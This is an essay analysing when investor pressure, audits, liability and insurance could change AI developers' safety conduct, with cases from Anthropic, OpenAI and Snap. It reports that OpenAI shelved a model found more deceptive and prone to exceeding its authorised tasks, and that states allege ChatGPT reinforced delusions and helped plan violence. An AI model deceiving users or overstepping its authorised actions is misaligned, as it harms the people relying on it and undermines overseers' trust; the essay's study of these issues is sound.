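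Six investors in Anthropic disagreed about its dispute with the Pentagon when they spoke to Mathews (2026) for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's position but objected to a public argument over national security, and noted that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the company had done the right thing even if it lost money, though he expected it to gain customers overall.

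These investors were small, and Anthropic's largest investors did not publicly support the restrictions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the head of the department, Pete Hegseth, and reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution, which could mean anything from helping Anthropic keep its restrictions to persuading it to drop them.

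The contract was worth only about $200 million, or 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The designation threatened far more because it could affect other customers. But Claude also became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Android stores, and Anthropic reported a record number of new users in a day. Investors therefore had a financial case for either position.

Investors clearly did not make Anthropic restrict military use, and some disliked the decision. The dispute did not cut off the company's funding either, since investors were eager to buy its shares in the public offering eight months later. Anthropic could probably afford to refuse because few customers left and its business was growing quickly. A developer that depended on government contracts might have faced much more united opposition from its investors.

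### Investors who want companies to move faster

Other investors are pressing companies to adopt AI more quickly. Dixon, Ryan and colleagues, in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*, describe several campaigns from early 2026:

- Starboard Value told the travel company TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster, and called its pace of change "unacceptable".
- Elliott Management urged London Stock Exchange Group to explain how AI would help it grow.
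- Irenic Capital told Snap, which owns Snapchat, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles".

A month after Irenic's letter, Snap announced it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Irenic could not have forced this, because Snap's two founders hold nearly all of the votes. Either Irenic persuaded them or they already wanted to cut costs. Founders who control a company can still accept a proposal they expect to raise profits, so investors who ask for speed have an advantage over those who ask for something expensive.

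Dixon and colleagues work for Edelman Smithfield, a consultancy that sells advice to companies facing activists and so has reason to make the threat seem serious. But its survey of more than 300 institutional investors supports the same conclusion. The investors ranked AI revenue as the most effective way to evaluate a company's AI strategy, and faster growth than competitors as the most important reason to invest.

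These campaigns mostly target companies that use AI rather than those that develop the leading models. They can still affect developers, because a company under pressure to deploy AI quickly may not wait for a safer product. Some of its managers might also let AI agents take riskier actions without a person's approval.

### What ESG funds and foundations own

Funds that screen their investments have mostly supported the AI industry. Ellmen (2026) writes in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* that ESG funds built up large holdings in technology companies from the early 2000s because the companies paid well, had good relations with communities and seemed to do little harm to the climate. Companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia have long been among the biggest investments of large American ESG index funds.

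Public opinion has changed much faster than these portfolios. In an August 2025 poll, 42% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and a year later 75% did. More than 500 municipalities have blocked or restricted new data centres, and New York State has imposed a one-year pause. Ellmen reports that sustainable investors are now asking whether they should own AI companies and, if so, which ones.

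No large investor appears to have excluded an AI developer because of how it tests or releases its models. The closest cases are about how customers use the technology. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold its Palantir shares in 2024 because it feared that the company's work for Israel could contribute to violations of international law. Storebrand kept its Alphabet shares and supported the 2026 proposal on government use, which suggests that it saw a better chance of changing Alphabet as a shareholder.

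In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for 250,000 shares in Anthropic. They invested because they believed its mission matched their own and that it differed from an industry concerned only with profit. Ellmen cites a report that the shares have since risen 50-fold, which would make them worth about $375 million.

The foundations' purchase of existing Anthropic shares in FTX's bankruptcy sale probably had almost no direct effect on Anthropic's conduct, because Anthropic received none of the money and other buyers were competing for the same stock. Public approval from respected foundations may have helped Anthropic's reputation or encouraged other developers to imitate it, but nobody has measured this. The main benefit of the investment has been to give the foundations much more money, which they could spend on grants for AI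 safety or anything else.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns. The decision was potentially expensive, and no investor is known to have requested it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

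OpenAI gave up the release of a finished product while it needed a lot of outside money and its competitors were releasing models. That is much closer to what safety campaigners want than a new committee or another report. However, the delay may have hurt OpenAI less than it first appeared to, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. A business is unlikely to give an AI agent access to its files and accounts if the agent deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions. A serious accident could have led to lawsuits or an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

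The available accounts credit OpenAI's own tests and standards, though investors might have mattered indirectly if its managers feared that a scandal would make it harder to raise money. For investors to have the same effect at another developer, they would need to know about similar test results before the model came out, and the developer would have to care how they responded.

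## Conditions under which investor pressure could change an AI developer's conduct

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any known pressure from investors. To bring about a decision like that at a developer that would rather go ahead, investors would need most of these conditions to hold:

- The developer needs outside money soon.
- Enough investors act together that the developer can't simply replace them.
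- They ask for something specific that they can check and the developer can afford.
- They have votes or contract terms that bind the developer.
- The harm costs them something, so they have a reason to keep pressing.
- Competitors do not simply take the business that the developer gives up.

Some of these conditions can substitute for others. Shareholders who can replace the board have leverage even if the company isn't short of cash. An investor who cares about the harm for its own sake has a reason to act when the harm doesn't cost money, but most large funds manage other people's savings and need a financial reason to act.

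### How many investors have to insist

Among the leading developers, OpenAI and the smaller Chinese companies most need outside money, but even they can ignore investors they can replace. Suppose a developer wants to raise $40 billion and investors offer $60 billion. If investors offering $10 billion insist on a safety condition, the developer can turn them away and still raise the full amount. It needs to accept the condition to raise the full amount only if investors offering more than $20 billion, a third of the total, insist on it. If investors offer five times what the developer wants, those offering more than four fifths of the money would have to insist.

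Investors have the most influence when a developer is struggling to raise money, which is also when the developer has the most reason to rush out a product. Investors would probably do better to offer money with conditions than to refuse it outright.

Investors struggle to act together when ownership is widely spread. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that at least 182 pension funds have invested in companies developing high-risk AI, a group of 32 that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In a private funding round, by contrast, one or two lead investors usually negotiate the main terms for all the investors. But the investors who discuss AI governance mostly work with listed shares. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries,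 and most participants came from teams that vote at and meet with listed companies.

### Terms in funding rounds and loans

An investor in a private round can ask for the right to see test results, a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or terms that release its money in instalments as the developer completes agreed steps. SoftBank made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI depend on a corporate reorganisation. An investor concerned about safety could similarly withhold, for example, the second half of its money until an outside expert confirms that the developer has secured its models against theft.

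The penalty for breaking a term has to exceed the gain. A developer might earn $500 million by releasing a model three months early. If its lender responded by adding half a percentage point to the interest rate on a $10 billion loan, that would cost the developer only $50 million a year. Withholding a $5 billion instalment would be a much stronger deterrent. A lender's harshest option is to demand immediate repayment, but this might bankrupt the developer and lose the lender its money, so the developer may not believe the threat.

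Contract terms also expire. A developer can end a loan's terms by refinancing, and most special rights of private investors end when the company goes public. Contract terms therefore work better for requiring a change before investors provide the money than for restraining the developer over many years.

No large AI funding round appears to have depended on outside testing of models, although most funding contracts for these rounds are confidential. The foundations that bought Anthropic shares in 2024 mainly gained a better view of the industry, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*. Mike Kubzansky, the outgoing head of Omidyar Network, one of those foundations, plans an investor network and a fund that would engage with developers and policymakers and invest in businesses such as algorithm auditors.

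### What an auditor could check

A term such as "develop AI responsibly" gives an investor nothing to enforce. A requirement to "let an independent auditor test every new model before release" is much better, but its value depends on what the auditor is able to examine.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a single system. At the second-lowest, they see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best current practice and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

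An audit clause written in 2026 would therefore be more likely to expose a careless developer than a dishonest one. It would also need to require repeated checks, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic reviews with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

The proposed audits would cover addiction to AI and self-harm as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and security, so investors could also use them to challenge manipulative products. The full report would go to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, so public shareholders might see only a summary, though a lender or lead investor could negotiate for more detail.

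It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. A developer that does both can look for a lenient one, whereas a group of lenders could choose the auditor and deduct the fee from the loan. The paper has several authors who work for organisations that test or audit AI, which would benefit if audits became common.

The audit should be cheap for a large developer, but acting on a bad result would be expensive. Investors have mostly obtained inexpensive changes from companies, so a developer may well accept an audit but resist a clause that lets the auditor delay a release.

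### When courts make harm expensive

Liability can give even selfish investors a reason to care about harm to other people. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits use state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). These laws let a state challenge how a company designs and describes a product without waiting for each injured user to sue.

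Eight states suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and is working on more, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

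Reports differ on how much similar claims have cost Meta. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that the same legal strategy won $942 million. The two figures may cover different cases. A payment of $18 billion would be about 2% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March. If investors thought there was a 50% chance of such a payment, they should value the company at about $9 billion less, even if none of them objected to its conduct.

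In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. Florida had become the first state to sue the company two months earlier, and eight other states sued two months later. The timing is consistent with pressure from the state lawsuits, but OpenAI may have started work on the product before Florida sued, and it was also facing dozens of private suits and a federal inquiry.

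Liability does little about harms such as disinformation, where no victim has an obvious claim. It also weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

### When insurers would regulate developers

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the owners can lose only their $50 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would save society $250 million a year, but the owners would not buy it because it would save them only $25 million.

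If the law made the developer insure the full $500 billion, the insurer would have to charge at least $500 million a year. It could charge $250 million less if the developer adopted the safeguard, and that discount would make the safeguard worth buying. But the insurer must check that the developer has adopted it. Otherwise insurance makes matters worse through what economists call moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them.

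Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, set conditions, charge careful customers less or refuse cover. But insurers competing for business have sometimes underpriced risks, accepted superficial compliance or encouraged customers to hide information.

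Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. It would help less with small risks and accidents that hurt customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Companion chatbots may be an exception, since users who become dependent on them may not leave.

Trout recommends a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they own together. Members of a mutual would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. The law would bar a developer from relying solely on an insurer it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

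Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that they seemed to be preparing to exclude these risks. By November such exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). A business that loses its cover may demand a safer model from its supplier, but no insurer is then inspecting the business or the supplier.

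Developers can't easily buy enough insurance even if they want it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A lender could reasonably require a developer to insure against ordinary accidents, but no developer could meet a demand for $500 billion of cover.

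Policymakers might also revive the insurance market for a different purpose, to speed up AI adoption. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to that end. Insurance that makes companies more willing to buy AI would not necessarily make developers more careful.

### How much safety profit alone would buy

Developers do some safety work without investor pressure because customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when customer demand leads to too little safety work. In its scenario, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI model lowers their costs but occasionally makes a harmful mistake, such as giving bad legal advice, which costs the business money through fines or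 a damaged reputation.

In the model, serving a customer costs *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI model, *N* is the effective amount of safety training, *b* is how expensive mistakes are, and β is how quickly mistakes become rarer with more training. The provider's safety training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

The provider does not bear the losses from the mistakes. It gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model, and it has to bargain with each of them over the fee. If it gets a fraction φ of the benefit, it weighs the full cost of training against only that fraction.

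When agencies pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the provider does φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the amount of training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the agencies' work. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider does a quarter of that amount. The agencies would pay the provider to do more if they could agree to share the cost, but each negotiates separately.

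Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. Each invests more in safety than would be best for the industry's profit, because lower costs also help it take customers from the others.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total safety training in this model and that larger fines increase it, though very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. The model has only one provider and leaves out catastrophic risks. It is a good explanation of why a developer might do too little about bad advice, but an investor can't use it to work out how much a developer should spend to prevent the theft of a dangerous AI model.

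### The universal owner's limits

An investor who owned both the provider and the travel agencies would want the provider to do whatever training was best for the companies' combined profit, regardless of how they split the gain. The universal owner argument applies the same reasoning to a fund that owns a little of every company.

In Tsoy's model, a common owner seeking to maximize the agencies' combined profit would want them to compete less on safety. If five agencies sell moderately similar services and mistakes fall in inverse proportion to training, his formulas imply that competition produces about 50% more safety training than the owner would want.

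The fund may also gain too little from any one decision to justify a campaign. Take again a fund that owns 0.3% of every company and a safeguard that costs a developer $100 million but saves other companies $300 million. The fund gains $600,000 if the developer adopts the safeguard. A campaign that raises the chance of adoption by five percentage points is therefore worth $30,000 to the fund, which is less than one analyst's annual salary.

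The argument is stronger for larger managers and greater dangers. Suppose a manager holds 5% of every company for its clients, and better security at AI developers would remove a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss to the economy. The manager's clients would gain $500 million on average, but if it charges 0.05% a year, it would earn only $250,000 a year in extra fees. Competing funds would gain as much without doing anything, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

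Diversified investors also profit from AI, so an investor who holds shares across the whole market might reasonably vote for faster AI development. If seven AI companies make up a fifth of a portfolio and a slowdown lowers their value by 10%, the portfolio loses 2%. The other four fifths would have to gain 2.5% to offset this, even though many of those companies also hope to profit from better AI.

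The argument fails most seriously for the worst outcomes. If there were a 1% chance that AI would destroy the economy or kill everyone, a fund interested only in returns would treat it as a 1% chance of losing its whole portfolio, and a sure gain of slightly more than 1% would make up for it. The people whose pensions the fund manages would be unlikely to accept that trade. Diversification doesn't help, since no other holding would pay out after such a disaster.

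### If competitors take the business

A developer that cancels or delays a product for safety may lose customers to one that does not. Investors who own shares in all the listed developers could in theory ask them to slow down together, but this could expose the investors to an antitrust lawsuit like the one Texas and other states brought against fund managers over coal. Private and Chinese developers might not join in.

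In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned that commercial incentives could create a race to the bottom (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he described a "Race to the Top" that works partly through recruitment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This would put pressure on competitors without involving investors, but the evidence is his own account of a strategy that also helps his company recruit.

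Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make serious harm more likely, and blames an unrestrained race for market share and investors' money. He argues against trusting Amodei to set the pace of AI development. Regulation can reward some uses of a technology and punish others for every company at once, which investors rarely do.

### Should safety advocates campaign for divestment?

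People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether divestment is worth their time. Skeptics argue that investors are so eager to fund AI that any effect would be tiny, and that safety groups should work on something more useful. Some own AI shares through index funds and say the returns let them spend more time or money on safety.

A rough calculation suggests that selling shares has little direct effect on AI companies' funding. If an investor sells $20,000 of AI shares, van der Beck's estimate for ESG stocks implies that the companies' combined value would fall by $14,000. If the companies issue new shares worth 1% of their value that year, they would raise $140 less. The investor might do as much good by keeping the shares and giving a few hundred dollars to safety research.

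*Investing in light of AI risk* notes that a company with a high share price can also use its shares to buy other companies and attract staff. The essay's writer has avoided Nvidia shares despite expecting them to soar, but still calls one person's purchase a drop in the ocean.

Supporters of divestment reply that it can support lobbying rather than replace it, because lawmakers find it easier to regulate an industry that is less popular and less profitable. They compare AI safety donors who invest in AI developers to climate donors who invest in oil companies. They also worry that people whose savings depend on AI will find reasons to oppose a pause in its development, and that a well-known safety advocate who invests in a developer makes it look more respectable.

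The possibility of human extinction is a weak argument for a campaign. Some argue that it makes even slight investor pressure matter, but it also makes an hour of lobbying or research more valuable, so the choice still depends on which option reduces the risk most.

Other donors buy AI shares so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly, a strategy called mission hedging. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tested the strategy under a range of assumptions and found that it usually looked worse than a portfolio chosen only for its balance of risk and return. That removes one reason for safety donors to hold extra AI shares, but doesn't settle whether they should own any.

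The disagreement over divestment depends mostly on whether it makes regulation more likely, and earlier campaigns offer at best suggestive evidence that it does. Someone can sell their shares in an afternoon, and avoiding a conflict of interest may be reason enough to do so. An organised campaign needs a much stronger case because it could take years of staff time.

### Two cases

The table applies the conditions to an imaginary start-up that earns more the longer people talk to its companion chatbot, and to Anthropic's recent decision to delay training a new model. In the second column, investors ask the start-up to offer breaks, stop the chatbot from pleading with users who want to leave, and limit its use by children. The third column is about whether investors could have forced Anthropic's delay.

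| Condition | Companion chatbot | Delayed training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs outside money | Passes if it must raise money soon | Fails; Anthropic has just raised over $100 billion |
| Enough investors act together | Passes if the lead investors agree | Fails; ownership is spread widely |
| Specific and checkable | Passes; auditors can test the chatbot and read its logs | Partly; only people inside can verify it |
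| Affordable | Doubtful; long conversations are the business | Passes for six weeks, doubtful for a year |
| Votes or contract terms | Passes if investors negotiate them | Fails; the founders can outvote everyone |
| Harm costs investors | Increasingly passes because of lawsuits | Partly; they would bear only some of a disaster |
| Competitors don't take the business | Fails without a rule for all | Fails without a rule for all |

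#### A companion chatbot built to prolong use

The start-up's investors could get these changes but might not want them. Suppose the start-up has revenue of $100 million a year and the changes would reduce this by a fifth, or $60 million over three years. If investors see a 20% chance that the current design will lead to a $300 million settlement in that time, the expected cost is also $60 million. If they see a higher chance, the safer design is more profitable. But a start-up with few assets might go bankrupt instead of paying, so its investors would have less to fear from a lawsuit.

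The lawsuits against OpenAI make that chance more credible, although ChatGPT is a general assistant and the states have not yet won. They also give investors a specific reason to ask about designs that build trust by being agreeable.

Competition is harder to deal with, because users who miss the old chatbot can download another one. OpenAI made a similar point in its answer to the states, saying it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

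If Meta sold the same chatbot, its investors could neither threaten its funding nor outvote Mark Zuckerberg. They would have to rely mainly on his fear of lawsuits and regulation.

#### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

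No investor is known to have asked for the delay, and Anthropic could easily afford it. In the third quarter its revenue was growing by 45% every three months. If the delay set back all of that growth by six weeks, quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion would be about $2.6 billion lower. The real cost is probably much smaller, because existing models will keep attracting customers.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced a six-week delay for extra security work. The rise added roughly $100 billion to the company's value, far more than the extra work could plausibly be worth. Investors may have been buying because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. One morning's trading can't separate the explanations, but it does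 suggest that shareholders will not necessarily punish a short delay.

Investors would have a better chance of forcing a delay at OpenAI, which needs their money. They could withhold an instalment until auditors had approved its security. They would need someone inside the company to confirm that training had stopped. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. But while OpenAI waited, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google, and its investors would bear the loss.

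Amodei's proposals show how much competitors matter. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic says it will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.
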